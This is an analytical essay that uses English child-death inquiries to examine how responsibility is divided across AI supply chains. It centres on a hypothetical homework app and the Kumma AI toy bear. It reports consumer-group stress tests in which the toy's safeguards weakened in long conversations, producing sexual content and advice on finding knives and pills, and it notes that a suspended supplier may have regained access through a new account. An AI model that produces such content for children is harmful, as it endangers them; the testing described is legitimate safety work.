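# Lessons from child protection inquiries for assigning responsibility across the AI supply chain

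## Child-death inquiries and AI supply chains

When a child in England dies or suffers serious harm, and public services already knew the family, a formal inquiry into what those services did usually follows. These inquiries range from public inquiries that hear witnesses on oath to local reviews that a council, a health body and a police force commission together. Since the 1970s, the people who run them have repeatedly described cases in which several agencies each held only part of the information and only part of the duty.

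AI products also come from many organisations. One company trains a model, another may adapt it, a third builds it into an app and a fourth distributes the app. Together they form an AI supply chain. When the product harms someone, it is often unclear which company should have prevented the harm and which should now answer for it. Child protection has half a century of documented experience with such questions. Whether that experience applies to AI is debatable, because software companies differ from children's services departments, and assessing this requires some facts about both.

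### Who protects a child

The local council has the lead role. Under the Children Act 1989 it must provide services to children in need, and it must make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Practitioners call these "section 47 enquiries", after the section of the Act. The council decides whether to open one and its social workers lead it, with help from police, health staff and teachers, according to the practitioners' manual Procedures Online. Under *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2023* (2023), the edition of the national guidance that applied until March 2026, two named people answer for the council's work. The director of children's services, a senior official, is professionally accountable, and the lead member, an elected councillor, is politically accountable.

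Other services see different parts of the child's life. Police officers investigate crimes and can take a child to safety in an emergency. Family doctors, health visitors and hospital staff see injuries and missed appointments. Teachers may see the child five days a week.

Above the level of individual cases, three local "safeguarding partners" determine how child protection arrangements should work, according to the House of Commons Library's *An overview of child protection legislation in England* (2023). They are the council, the police and the integrated care board, which is the NHS body that plans health services for the area. Accountability for the arrangements is "equally shared" among the partners and rests with the chief executives of the council and the health board and the chief officer of police, according to *Guidance for Safeguarding Partners* (2025) from the Child Safeguarding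 Practice Review Panel, the national body that oversees reviews of serious cases. Schools are not a fourth partner, but according to the Department for Education, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 automatically brings them into the local arrangements.

English child protection assigns responsibility in two ways. A section 47 enquiry has a lead agency and is headed by a named officer, while three agencies share equal responsibility for the wider system. Anyone who concludes from the inquiries that "nobody owned the problem" has to say which problem, because on paper somebody was responsible for the section 47 enquiry.

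### What follows a death

A statutory public inquiry is the most powerful type of inquiry. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister may set one up when events have caused, or could cause, public concern. The minister appoints the chair and writes the terms of reference, which set the inquiry's subject and whether it will make recommendations. The chair can take evidence on oath, summon witnesses and demand documents, but the panel has no powers outside those terms. The inquiry into the Southport attack of July 2024 is a recent example.

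Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the panel may not rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it may find facts from which a reader might infer liability. The Act's explanatory notes acknowledge the strong feeling, after a notorious event, that an inquiry should settle who is to blame. They respond that inquiries are not courts, and that they exist to establish facts, recommend changes and help restore public confidence. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the recommendations are not legally binding.

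Far more often, a death from abuse or neglect leads to something smaller. The process has fixed steps:

1. The council notifies the national Panel within five working days of learning that a child has died or suffered serious harm, where it knows or suspects abuse or neglect.
2. The three safeguarding partners complete a "rapid review" within 15 working days of that notification. They gather the basic facts and deal with any immediate danger to other children.
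3. The partners decide whether to commission a local child safeguarding practice review, the successor to what older writing calls a serious case review. If the case is complex or of national importance, the Panel may commission a national review.

A local review under section 16F of the *Children Act 2004* is meant to identify improvements that people in the area should make. The partners supervise the reviewer and must publish the report unless they think publication inappropriate. According to *Child Safeguarding Practice Reviews*, a manual for local staff, holding individuals or agencies to account is the job of employers, professional regulators and, in exceptional cases, the criminal courts, rather than reviewers. Under the manual, partners are also asked to choose reviewers who can understand events as the staff involved saw them at the time.

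This design is awkward because the partners who commission the review also run the agencies whose work the reviewer examines. The Panel provides an outside check, since it receives the rapid reviews and final reports and can start a national review of its own. The UK government committed in *Establishing a Child Protection Authority in England* (2026) to replacing the Panel with a new authority once Parliament has passed the necessary legislation.

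The routine child death review, by contrast, does not depend on suspicion. Under section 16M of the *Children Act 2004*, the council and the integrated care board must arrange a review of the death of every child normally resident in their area, whether a baby dies of a heart defect or a teenager dies in a car crash. The UK government's *Child Death Review Statutory and Operational Guidance (England)* (2018) describes two stages. First, the professionals who cared for the child or investigated the death meet to discuss it. Then a panel of senior professionals with no named responsibility for that child's care looks at the case afresh. If the council and the care board think somebody ought to act, they must tell that person, but their duty ends there. They can, however, require information and ask a court to order a body to provide it. Under North East Lincolnshire Council's local guidance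 (2025), staff should assure families that the aim is to learn lessons and not to allocate blame.

None of these procedures determines civil or criminal liability. Criminal courts decide guilt, and civil courts decide who pays compensation. This limits the lessons that the inquiries offer. Their reports are good evidence of how duties and information were spread across agencies before a death, but much weaker evidence of who ought to pay, because that question was outside the inquiries' remit.

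### A homework app and the companies behind it

A hypothetical homework app for children aged nine to thirteen uses a language model to answer their questions as a patient tutor would. Four companies help supply the app. The model developer trained a general-purpose model, which it supplies to thousands of customers. The fine-tuner, a firm that specialises in education, trained that model further on examples of good tutoring, which changed how it behaves. The app deployer, which EU law often calls a "provider", built the fine-tuned model into a product and sells it to families. The app store is where parents find and install the app.

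| Company | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its training data and test results; conversations that pass through its own servers, within the limits of its contracts; complaints from many customers | The model's behaviour in every product that uses it; filters on its servers; terms of use; a customer's access |
| Fine-tuner | The tutoring examples it used; the model's behaviour before and after, if it tests both | Tone, subject knowledge, willingness to leave the topic; by accident, safety behaviour that the developer had trained in |
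| App deployer | Accounts, stated ages, hours of use, conversation logs, emails from parents | The standing instructions to the model, age checks, time limits, alerts to parents, the choice of model, whether the app stays on sale |
| App store | The app's description and age rating, download figures, public reviews, reports from users | Admission to the store, the age rating, removal |

Engineering and contracts can shift these boundaries considerably. If the developer publishes its model for anyone to download, it sees none of the conversations and cannot recall the copies. The deployer may have a good reason to promise parents that it deletes every chat after a day, but doing so removes the chain's richest source of warning signs. One company may also fill two of the roles, or all four.

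Suppose a twelve-year-old begins to mention, between questions about fractions, that he is frightened to go home. The app replies with something cheerful and returns to the fractions. Testers at the developer had noticed that the model tends to miss such hints in long conversations. The fine-tuner had trained it to keep pupils on task. The deployer logs every conversation but employs nobody to read the logs. The app store has two reviews from parents who found the app "strange" about personal matters. Anyone who saw all of this together would be alarmed, but nobody does, and each item by itself looks like ordinary business.

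The app is invented, but researchers describe real chains in similar terms. Cobbe and Singh (2023), in *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?*, discuss products that companies build from components that other companies control. Singh, a computer scientist, points out that each participant sees only part of the chain, which makes it hard to judge whether a component suits a particular use. Cobbe, who works on law and regulation, adds that the participants and their contributions can change quickly. She stresses that very few companies have the computing power and data to develop or run the most advanced systems. The developer in the homework example would therefore probably be very large, and the deployer might be tiny by comparison. A fair division of duties has to account for that difference in power as well as the difference in what each can see.

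### Three meanings of "responsible"

"The deployer is responsible" can mean at least three things, and many arguments about AI go wrong because people switch between these meanings.

It may mean that the deployer has a duty to act before any harm occurs, like the council's duty to make enquiries about a child at risk. For the homework app, the equivalent might be a duty to detect signs of distress and report them to a trained person.

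Responsibility may mean that the deployer has a duty to explain afterwards. A police officer fulfils such a duty by giving evidence to a public inquiry, whether or not the officer did anything wrong. An AI developer would do the same by giving its test results to an investigator.

Or it may mean that the deployer is liable, so a court can punish it or order it to pay compensation. Child protection professionals may also lose their jobs or registration, which is a penalty even though no court imposes it.

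Responsibility for preventing harm, accounting for it and paying for it can each exist without the others. In a 2019 case against Poole council, the UK Supreme Court held that a council's statutory powers and duties to protect children do not by themselves make it liable in negligence when it fails to protect them. Conversely, a legislature could make an app store pay for harm it had no means of foreseeing, because the store has money and the injured family needs it. A developer might have to give investigators a full explanation but owe the family nothing. So when someone proposes that one company should "own" the risks of an AI product, it is worth asking which of these responsibilities the company would have.

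### The problem of many hands

The homework app and the child protection partnership share a difficulty that the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. In "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials" (1980), he argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

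Thompson preferred to assess each official separately, asking whether the person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. This is slow and requires detailed knowledge of who knew what, but it is fairer than the two familiar alternatives, both of which Thompson rejected. The hierarchical approach holds whoever is at the top responsible, which is simple, but that person may have known nothing and had little real control. The collective approach holds everyone in the group, or the organisation itself, responsible, so people who did very different things carry the same blame, or nobody in particular carries any.

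Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors contributed, as did the lack of hardware safeguards, inadequate testing and the manufacturer's overconfidence about the machine's safety. The operator at the controls was closest to the injury but had no part in these failures. Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, along with treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. She also warned against treating compensation as a substitute for accountability, since a company can pay the victim without anyone explaining what went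 wrong.

If each participant can reasonably expect another to deal with a risk, all of them may leave it alone, and a good explanation afterwards will not help the child who was harmed. For AI, this practical problem matters more than allocating moral blame.

Four views compete over what to do about this:

- **One accountable owner:** for each product, one named body or person must see that someone assesses and deals with the risks, whoever does the work.
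- **Duties divided by control:** each company should answer for the part of the risk that it can see and change.
- **Liability for the whole loss:** an injured person should be able to recover everything from any liable supplier in the chain, which may then claim shares from the others.
- **Investigation before blame:** investigators should first work out how the system as a whole allowed the harm, and treat any individual's error as something to explain.

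## What the inquiries found, from Maria Colwell to Southport

The four views differ partly over what goes wrong when several organisations share a duty, and the inquiry reports are the fullest evidence on that question. Fifty years of these reports give good support to the common claim that nobody had the whole picture. In several of the best-known cases, though, an agency plainly had the duty and its staff did not carry it out, so the other common claim, that nobody was in charge, is true of Southport but not of those cases.

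### Maria Colwell and Jasmine Beckford

Maria Colwell was seven when her stepfather killed her in Brighton in January 1973. She had lived for years with an aunt and uncle before going back to her mother's home under council supervision. Neighbours and teachers had raised concerns with several bodies. The government's committee of inquiry reported in 1974 and blamed much of the failure on poor communication between those bodies. Over the following years, local agencies set up joint committees, case conferences and registers of children at risk so that people could share what they each knew.

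Jasmine Beckford died in 1984, aged four, while social workers from the London borough of Brent were supervising her family. They had returned her to parents who had already abused her. Munro (1999), in *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work*, describes how the social workers accepted the parents' word that all was well. They did not check it by seeing Jasmine, who was steadily losing weight, or by contacting her school, where her attendance was erratic. The parents stage-managed one visit to hide from the social worker that Jasmine had a broken leg and could not stand properly. The inquiry called her death "a predictable and preventible homicide".

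The two cases point to different faults. In Maria's case, the information was held in several places and nobody put it together. In Jasmine's case, one department was responsible and could have learned much of what it needed from a phone call, but its staff had already decided that the family was doing well.

### Victoria Climbié

Victoria Climbié spent eleven months in England. Her parents had let a great-aunt, Marie-Therese Kouao, bring her to Europe because they hoped she would get a better education. Kouao and her boyfriend, Carl Manning, beat Victoria, tied her up and made her sleep in the bath in an unheated bathroom. She died in February 2000, aged eight, and the pathologist recorded 128 injuries. A jury convicted both adults of murder.

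Ministers had to set up three inquiries into Victoria Climbié's death, each under a different Act, to cover social services, health and the police, as The National Archives' *Records of The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* explains. Lord Laming, a former chief inspector of social services, ran them as one.

Victoria had not been hidden from public services. Laming (2003), in *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry*, listed the ones that knew her:

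- three housing authorities, beginning with the homeless persons' unit in Ealing, west London
- social workers in four London boroughs: Ealing, Brent, Haringey and Enfield
- the Metropolitan Police's child protection officers in Brent and Haringey
- a specialist centre run by the children's charity NSPCC
- two hospitals, both of which admitted her on suspicion that someone had deliberately harmed her

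Laming found that, by the end, the services knew little or nothing more about Victoria Climbié than they had when the homeless unit first referred her to Ealing's social workers in April 1999.

The inquiry's counsel identified twelve key occasions when a service could have intervened successfully, and several more emerged during the hearings. Laming judged that none of these interventions would have required great skill. Sometimes a manager needed only to ask a relevant question or open a case file. In Victoria's last weeks, a social worker knocked at the door several times, got no reply and assumed that the family had moved away. Haringey's social services formally closed the case on the day Victoria died.

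These services did share information, but its meaning changed as it passed between them. One hospital consultant told the inquiry that she could not account for how others had interpreted what she said. Another realised how deep the misunderstanding was only after rereading a letter. A participant in one of the inquiry's seminars described a more general frustration: reviewers who assemble a long chronology after a death can see a pattern emerging well before it, but at the time the family doctor, the emergency department and the police each held one part and nobody was putting the parts together.

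Even so, Laming thought the legislation was basically sound and the failure was in implementing it, and he directed most of his criticism at senior managers. The chief executive of Brent council described his own role as "strategic". In 1998/1999 the government's funding formula allowed Brent £28 million for children and families, but the council spent £14.5 million. Ealing's manual for its field staff did not mention the Children Act 1989. Haringey suspended junior staff after the death, while some of their most senior colleagues were moving to other jobs. According to the University of Huddersfield's *Background to the Victoria Climbié Inquiry*, this was the first such inquiry to fault senior managers as well as practitioners.

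Laming made 108 recommendations, including a clear line of accountability from front-line staff to a cabinet minister, and wanted 82 of them carried out within six months. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A management solution to keeping children safe* argued that the evidence did not support placing so much blame on the organisation of social services and the mistakes of individuals, and warned that Laming's remedies might be ineffective or even harmful.

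### Sara Sharif

Surrey children's services had known Sara Sharif's family since before her birth in 2013. Her father, Urfan Sharif, and her stepmother, Beinash Batool, murdered her in August 2023, when she was ten. The local safeguarding partnership published its review on 13 November 2025, according to Surrey Police. Two independent reviewers, Jane Wonnacott and Russell Wate, wrote it after hearing from more than forty practitioners, two sets of neighbours and members of the family.

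Much of what the reviewers found concerns information that was known at one point but not kept or passed on. Sara's father had attended a programme for perpetrators of domestic abuse, where serious incidents came to light, but he did not complete it. Staff never put this information on the child's main record, according to *Sara Sharif*, a summary of the case by the training firm SSS Learning. In 2018 the family-support charity Home-Start began working with the household without knowing its safeguarding history, and described the father as charming. *Sara Sharif what we now know from the safeguarding review* (2025), by the Transparency Project, a charity that explains the family courts, adds that professionals relied on the father's own account of having finished the domestic abuse programme.

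Judges could also miss disagreement between professionals. The family court had considered Sara's care in two sets of proceedings by the time she was three. In such cases the council's social workers propose a plan, and a children's guardian, an independent social worker, represents the child. The Transparency Project points out that if the guardian has doubts but finally supports the plan, the judge sees agreement and has difficulty testing those doubts. Guidance now sets out how social workers and guardians should discuss and record their differences.

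The decisive events came in the last months of Sara Sharif's life. Bruising was first recorded in June 2022, according to Social Work Today's *Sara Sharif* (2025). In March 2023 staff at her school saw three bruises on her face. She had been absent, the explanations for her absence were inconsistent, and her behaviour in class had changed. The school referred her to the council. According to Zen Educate's *Children's safeguarding case study*, council staff gathered information from health services and a sibling's school, telephoned the father, and decided that no further social work was necessary.

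A month later her father and stepmother took Sara out of school to educate her at home. No rule required professionals to meet the parents first, even in a case with such a long history, and nobody consulted Sara's mother. Surrey staff usually offered a home visit within ten days but did not do so in this case. They finally tried to visit on 7 August, the week Sara died, but went to the wrong address. Eichler (2025), in *Council staff visited wrong house before Sara Sharif's murder*, reports that they scheduled the next attempt for September.

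The government told Parliament that the review showed agencies had failed to "join the dots" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That describes the earlier years better than March 2023, by which time the school had connected several of the concerns and referred them to the one agency with a statutory duty to make enquiries. The reviewers' first finding was that staff at that agency did not follow the expected safeguarding process or properly consider the bruising alongside the inconsistent explanations. They also found that practitioners across health, education and social care were short-staffed and unsure what information they could seek or share. Sara's case therefore involved both scattered information and an agency that did not carry out its duty, and the second failure came closer to her death.

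### Southport

The Southport case involved the same services, but here the danger came from a young person and threatened other children. On 29 July 2024 a seventeen-year-old killed Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and seriously injured others. Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired appeal judge, chaired the Southport Inquiry (2026), whose Phase 1 report refers to the attacker only as AR. Fulford identified five overlapping problems, and put first the failure of any organisation to take ownership of the risk. Agencies also handled information badly, excused AR's violence as a product of his autism, and failed to look into what he did online. His parents obstructed the people trying to deal with him.

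At thirteen, AR had already shown how dangerous he was. In October 2019 he told Childline, a telephone helpline, that he wanted to kill another pupil, and he admitted to police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times. His school expelled him. On 11 December he went back with a kitchen knife and a modified hockey stick, looking for the same pupil, and attacked another child when staff chased him. Fulford thought this should have led every agency involved to treat him as a high risk to others.

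The Southport Inquiry asked witnesses who had been responsible for that risk, and got no consistent answer. A police community safety team regarded Prevent, the government's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, as the lead after AR was referred to it. Other officers considered their part finished each time they sent a report to the council's safeguarding hub, which sorts such reports, and they did not routinely hear what happened next. The council's director of children's social care thought the forensic child mental health service was the main agency trained to assess whether a child endangers others.

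That service held a meeting in January 2020 where the agencies discussed who should assess AR but named no lead. Someone said that his new school had been left "holding the baby". In March the service closed the case without a structured assessment, reasoning that it could add nothing until he had an autism diagnosis. At the hearings, only the youth justice service accepted that it had been responsible for assessing his risk, and only during a court order that ended in January 2021.

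Meanwhile the case kept moving. In the chronology below, "Early Help" is the council's support service for families whose problems are not serious enough for child protection, and families must consent to it.

| When | What reached the agencies | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | AR's threats and knife-carrying | Police alerted the council's hub, which sent the case to Early Help; the child mental health service closed the school's referral after two days |
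| 5 December 2019 | First referral to Prevent, from his new school | Prevent closed it on 31 January 2020 |
| 11 December 2019 | The attack at his old school | Children's social care took over, then stepped the case down to Early Help in March 2020 |
| June 2020 to January 2021 | The new school's request that Early Help stay involved; AR's assault on his father | Early Help closed the case, reopened it and agreed to close it again; youth justice closed its own case in the same week |
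| February and April 2021 | Second and third referrals to Prevent | Prevent closed each after about two weeks |
| November 2021 | Two emergency calls about violence at home | Police sent reports to the hub; Early Help, which was working with AR again, closed the case on 14 March 2022 |
| 17 March 2022 | AR on a bus with a knife, saying he had wanted to stab someone | Police took him home without arresting him; the hub closed the report within days |
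| April 2023 | His father's request for support | Early Help reopened the case and closed it in September |
| July 2024 | A final mental health risk assessment | The mental health service closed the case on 23 July, six days before the attack |

Fulford called this a "merry-go-round" of referrals, assessments, closures and hand-offs. Each step had a reason someone could write down, such as an address in the wrong area, a missing diagnosis, a refusal to engage or a threshold the case did not meet.

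The thresholds explain a good deal, because the three frameworks that brought agencies together had been designed for other problems. Child protection meetings are held to decide whether a child is suffering harm or likely to suffer it. Seven services discussed AR on 17 December 2019, six days after the attack with the hockey stick, and concluded there was no evidence that he or his brother was at risk of significant harm. That conclusion fitted the framework's purpose, which did not include assessing the danger to other pupils. Prevent officers looked for signs that he was being drawn into terrorism and decided there were none. Early Help tried to improve life within the family. The scheme that manages dangerous offenders was very unlikely to take a child with his record.

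The poor fit left a gap, but people also misjudged cases that the rules would have let them take. Prevent could have passed AR to a multi-agency panel, and the Southport Inquiry found that it should have done so on all three referrals, given what its officers ought to have known.

The agencies knew less about AR as time passed. In March 2020 a youth justice worker rated his risk of serious harm as medium, apparently unaware that he had said he meant to use the knives. In December a colleague lowered the rating to low. In February 2024 a mental health worker recorded his risks to others as "none" on a form. Fulford found nothing in those years to suggest that the danger had diminished. During that time AR was buying machetes and the ingredients for ricin, a poison.

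This dilution had many small causes. Mental health service staff received the forensic team's letters but mistakenly never scanned them into AR's record. Early Help would not share its assessment without consent from AR's father, who refused. When AR changed schools in March 2022, his old school sent a full file, but the new one did not open it until after the attack. A psychiatrist who took over his treatment that summer did not know most of his history of violence.

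According to the Southport Inquiry, AR's lost history mattered most in the bus incident. Two probationary constables who knew very little about his past dealt with it, and their force attributed it to mental health. Fulford concluded that if the agencies had had even a roughly adequate understanding of that past, police would have arrested AR and in all probability searched his home. They would then have found the ricin seeds and a terrorist manual on his computer.

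Staff at the Acorns School, a unit for excluded pupils where AR went after his expulsion, saw much of this early. In December 2019 they wrote to a police officer that he might "fall through the cracks" and that a serious incident was possible. They made all three Prevent referrals and asked for a joint assessment of his risk, but they had little power to make anyone else act and never got the assessment.

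Fulford accepted that all the workers had acted in good faith, and described most of them as a mixture of strengths and weaknesses. He concluded that the attack would not have happened if AR's parents had reported what they knew in the week before it. Separately, he concluded that the attack was "highly likely" not to have happened if suitable arrangements and reasonable resources had existed from December 2019. He therefore asked the inquiry's second phase to consider a single agency or structure for such cases.

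### Munro's forty-five reports

Famous cases may be unusual, so Munro's 1999 study is useful for its breadth. She gathered all 45 available child abuse inquiry reports published in Britain between 1973 and 1994 and classified each criticism of professionals by the type of error. The reports ranged from pamphlets to substantial books, so the absence of a criticism did not prove that practice had been good.

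A quarter of the reports criticised nobody and considered the deaths unpredictable given what was then known about child abuse. Forty-two per cent cleared social workers of blame or even praised them, which is hard to reconcile with the press coverage such reports usually attract.

Twelve reports concluded that professionals might have assessed the risk more accurately if they had pooled what they knew. Munro gives the example of Stephen Meurs, who died of malnutrition before anyone put together what the different professionals knew. His family doctor knew that his mother was severely depressed. The health visitor had called at the home but had not been able to see him, and his grandfather and a neighbour had complained to the social worker about his care.

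Most of the twelve reports date from before 1979. Munro suggests that such criticism may have become rarer because agencies adopted the procedures that the early inquiries had recommended. Criticism of assessments for resting on too little evidence did not fall in the same way, however. Meetings and forms had made information available, and people still did not use it:

- Sixteen reports criticised professionals for ignoring a family's past when they assessed its present.
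- Ten said that they had missed a pattern of rising risk.
- Twenty-five said that they had failed to recognise known risk factors.
- In eight cases social workers had not looked at their own files. One of them overlooked the fact that the child was on the child protection register.

Messages also changed as people passed them on. Forty per cent of the inquiries reported an undetected communication error that had serious consequences. Darryn Clarke's relatives told police that they could not find the little boy and feared his mother's boyfriend might hurt him. By the time the warning reached a senior social worker, it was about a little girl at a known address who might be neglected.

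The most persistent criticism Munro found was that professionals were slow to revise a judgment. In fourteen cases, they investigated an allegation, decided that it was unfounded or that the risk was low, and then investigated further allegations poorly. Social workers were also more sceptical of children who reported abuse than of those who denied it. Ten reports discussed what children had told them. Seven of the children denied abuse or backed their parents' story, and social workers believed them all, wrongly in six cases according to the inquiries. The other three truthfully said that they were being abused, but social workers did not believe them.

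It also mattered who reported the harm. When professionals changed their minds, it was usually because a doctor had reported an injury, while neighbours and relatives reported many injuries to little effect. Ten of the fourteen cases in which nobody saw the risk involved referrals from members of the public, whereas every referral came from a professional in the twelve cases where investigators recognised a significant risk.

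Munro attributes these errors to ordinary habits of thought. People remember what is vivid or recent and hold on to first impressions, so a talk with a charming parent outweighs an old file. Her account fits the later cases well. Surrey's staff accepted a father's explanation over the telephone. In Southport, agencies had come to see AR's violence as a matter of autism or mental health, and they saw it the same way in March 2022, when he had a knife and said he had wanted to stab someone.

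### Only the cases that ended badly

Reviews have since become routine. Between April 2023 and March 2024 the national Panel analysed 330 notifications of serious incidents and 82 local reviews, according to CPOMS's *Child Safeguarding Practice Review 2023/2024*. Some of the reviews concern incidents from up to three years earlier, so the 82 are not all drawn from the 330 notifications. The year before, the Panel received 393 notifications, including 146 about deaths and 227 about serious harm.

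The national review that followed the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson in 2020 repeated familiar themes. It described a fragmented system in which agencies believed in working together but rarely managed it. Information sharing was particularly weak, and relatives' worries went unheeded, as the Children's Commissioner noted in response.

The reviews all begin with a child who has died or suffered serious harm, so even a large number of them cannot show on their own which failings make harm more likely. Sixteen of Munro's forty-five reports, or 36 per cent, criticised the neglect of a family's history. To learn whether such neglect makes a death more likely, a researcher would need to know how often social workers neglect the history of families whose children come to no harm. If that figure is also about 36 per cent, the inquiries have described how busy people normally work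 and have not found a cause of death. The same problem applies to hand-offs, because agencies pass cases to one another all the time and public inquiries do not examine the ones that turn out well.

Warning signs are also less informative than an inquiry can make them look. Munro cites Browne and Saqi's estimate that screening 10,000 children in the general population, using the risk factors known in 1988, would correctly identify 33 high-risk cases, miss 7 and wrongly flag 1,195 families. About 97 per cent of the alarms would be false. An inquiry into one of the 33 would find the signs plainly recorded, but its readers would not read about the 1,195 families who showed them too. Hindsight bias also makes the signs look clearer than they did at the time.

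Reports on deaths also encourage earlier and firmer action. Only two of the forty-five inquiries, on Cleveland in north-east England and on Orkney in Scotland, dealt with excessive intervention. In both places professionals had removed large numbers of children from their homes on suspicion of sexual abuse, and the inquiries strongly criticised their overconfidence. The *Child Safeguarding Review Panel annual report 2023 to 2024* warns that agencies probably under-report serious incidents, so even the list of bad outcomes is likely to be incomplete.

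Munro acknowledges that inquiries are a biased sample but thinks they are fairly representative of practice, partly because professionals who read them recognise their own work. For her finding that professionals are slow to change their minds, she also has better evidence that doesn't rely on inquiries into deaths. Farmer and Owen studied 120 case conferences, the meetings at which professionals discuss a child at risk, and found that later meetings usually endorsed the first assessment even when it was deficient. Munro cites no comparable study of whether dividing a duty among several agencies makes harm more likely.

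## The same gaps in AI harms, and where the comparison fails

The inquiry reports describe some duties that no agency thought it had and others that an agency plainly had but did not carry out. Both kinds of failure appear in the short history of Kumma, a talking teddy bear sold by the toy company FoloToy. Outsiders tested the bear more than once and published their findings, so its record is fuller than that of most AI products. The evidence comes from adults who bought the toy and talked to it, and none of it concerns an injured child.

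### One bear, two models

Kumma, an AI toy bear, cost $99, shipped from China and came with no stated age range. A device zipped inside the bear sent the user's words over the internet to a language model and spoke the reply. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but owners could choose others through a web page. Researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys and questioned them about dangerous objects, drugs, sex and religion. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the toys' answers.

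When running on GPT-4o, Kumma named likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding advice to ask an adult. Early in a conversation, it tended to give a little information about sex or drugs when asked, then change the subject. It became less cautious in conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour. The bear described sexual practices in detail and introduced ones the researchers had not mentioned, including role play between teachers and students. When the researchers switched the bear to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, and asked how to light a match, it gave numbered steps and warned that matches are for grown-ups.

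Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex the way they did, and that the same question could get a different answer next time. But OpenAI already knew about the underlying weakness, having written in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

Another of the toys, a plush rocket from the US company Curio, refused most of the same questions and stayed within its limits in long conversations. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's information, so the rocket and the bear may have used models from the same developer. PIRG could not establish which model Curio used, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a toy company can do a good deal to make a general-purpose model safer for children. Changing developers would not have been enough to fix Kumma, which gave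 unsafe answers on both models.

### A suspension and a return to sale

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies a day after PIRG published, and FoloToy stopped selling Kumma for a while, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy changed the toy after an internal safety audit (Combs, 2025). By mid-December Kumma was on sale again. PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks.

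Judged on that month alone, the supply chain worked fairly well, because someone found a fault, the supplier cut off its customer, and the customer repaired the product. But neither company is known to have acted before a consumer group embarrassed them.

The suspension was also hard to verify. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* gives three possible explanations: FoloToy's advertising may have been false, it may have opened a new account under another name, or it may have been using a model that OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. Neither parents nor PIRG had any way to tell which was correct.

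A new account would have been easy to get. PIRG's researchers signed up as developers with five AI companies for a report published that month. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each time. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had asked about minors but did not block the chatbot in that time.

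These companies restrict children's use of their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI set a minimum age of 13 and Anthropic sets 18, while Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors. But PIRG found at least five toys advertised online as running on Google's Gemini, and more than two dozen advertised as running on some leading model. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that if she were an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children.

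Such a list would be the counterpart of the child protection register. It would be cheap, and a developer cannot check its riskiest customers first without one, but it would help only if someone consulted it.

### Who could have stopped Kumma

By November 2025 several parties had some means of finding the fault or ending the sales.

| Party | What it knew or could have found out | What it could do |
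|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | That its safeguards weaken in long conversations; activity on its own service, which it says it monitors for violations | Refuse or suspend FoloToy's account |
| Mistral | Its own test results; FoloToy's use of the model, if requests went to Mistral's servers | Withdraw access, if it supplied the model from those servers |
| FoloToy | How the finished bear behaved on every model it offered | Test long conversations, filter answers, limit the choice of models, stop sales |
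| Parents | What they happened to overhear; the choice of models, if they opened the web page | Switch the bear off |
| PIRG | Nothing, until it bought a bear | Publish |

Anyone who bought the $99 bear and talked to it for an hour could find the fault, without piecing together information from across the supply chain. FoloToy could have found it before selling a single bear, though it is not publicly known whether the company ever held a long test conversation. In this respect Kumma is closer to Jasmine Beckford's case, where the responsible department did not check, than to Maria Colwell's.

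The dealings between OpenAI and FoloToy look more like Southport. OpenAI confirmed to Murray and colleagues that it does not allow anyone under 13 to use any of its models. It also referred them to its usage policies, which require its business customers to "keep minors safe". It offered those customers tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not tell whether anyone had to use them. The Southport police officers who sent reports to the council's hub, and then considered their part finished, had reasoned in much the same way, that a suitable body had received the matter and rules set out what it should do. Cross complained that AI companies were leaving child safety to third parties they had not vetted "and walking away".

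Even the critics chose different targets. PIRG's March report focused on the model developers. In the same month, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, to investigate Mattel and other toy companies, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026). By November, more than 150 groups and experts were writing to Amazon and eBay.

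### California bans the toy

The repair to Kumma did not fix other toys. PIRG tested seven in 2026, and two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. Their filters, too, became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Mortimer's *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (2026) reported that campaigners in Britain had found at least 28 AI toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing.

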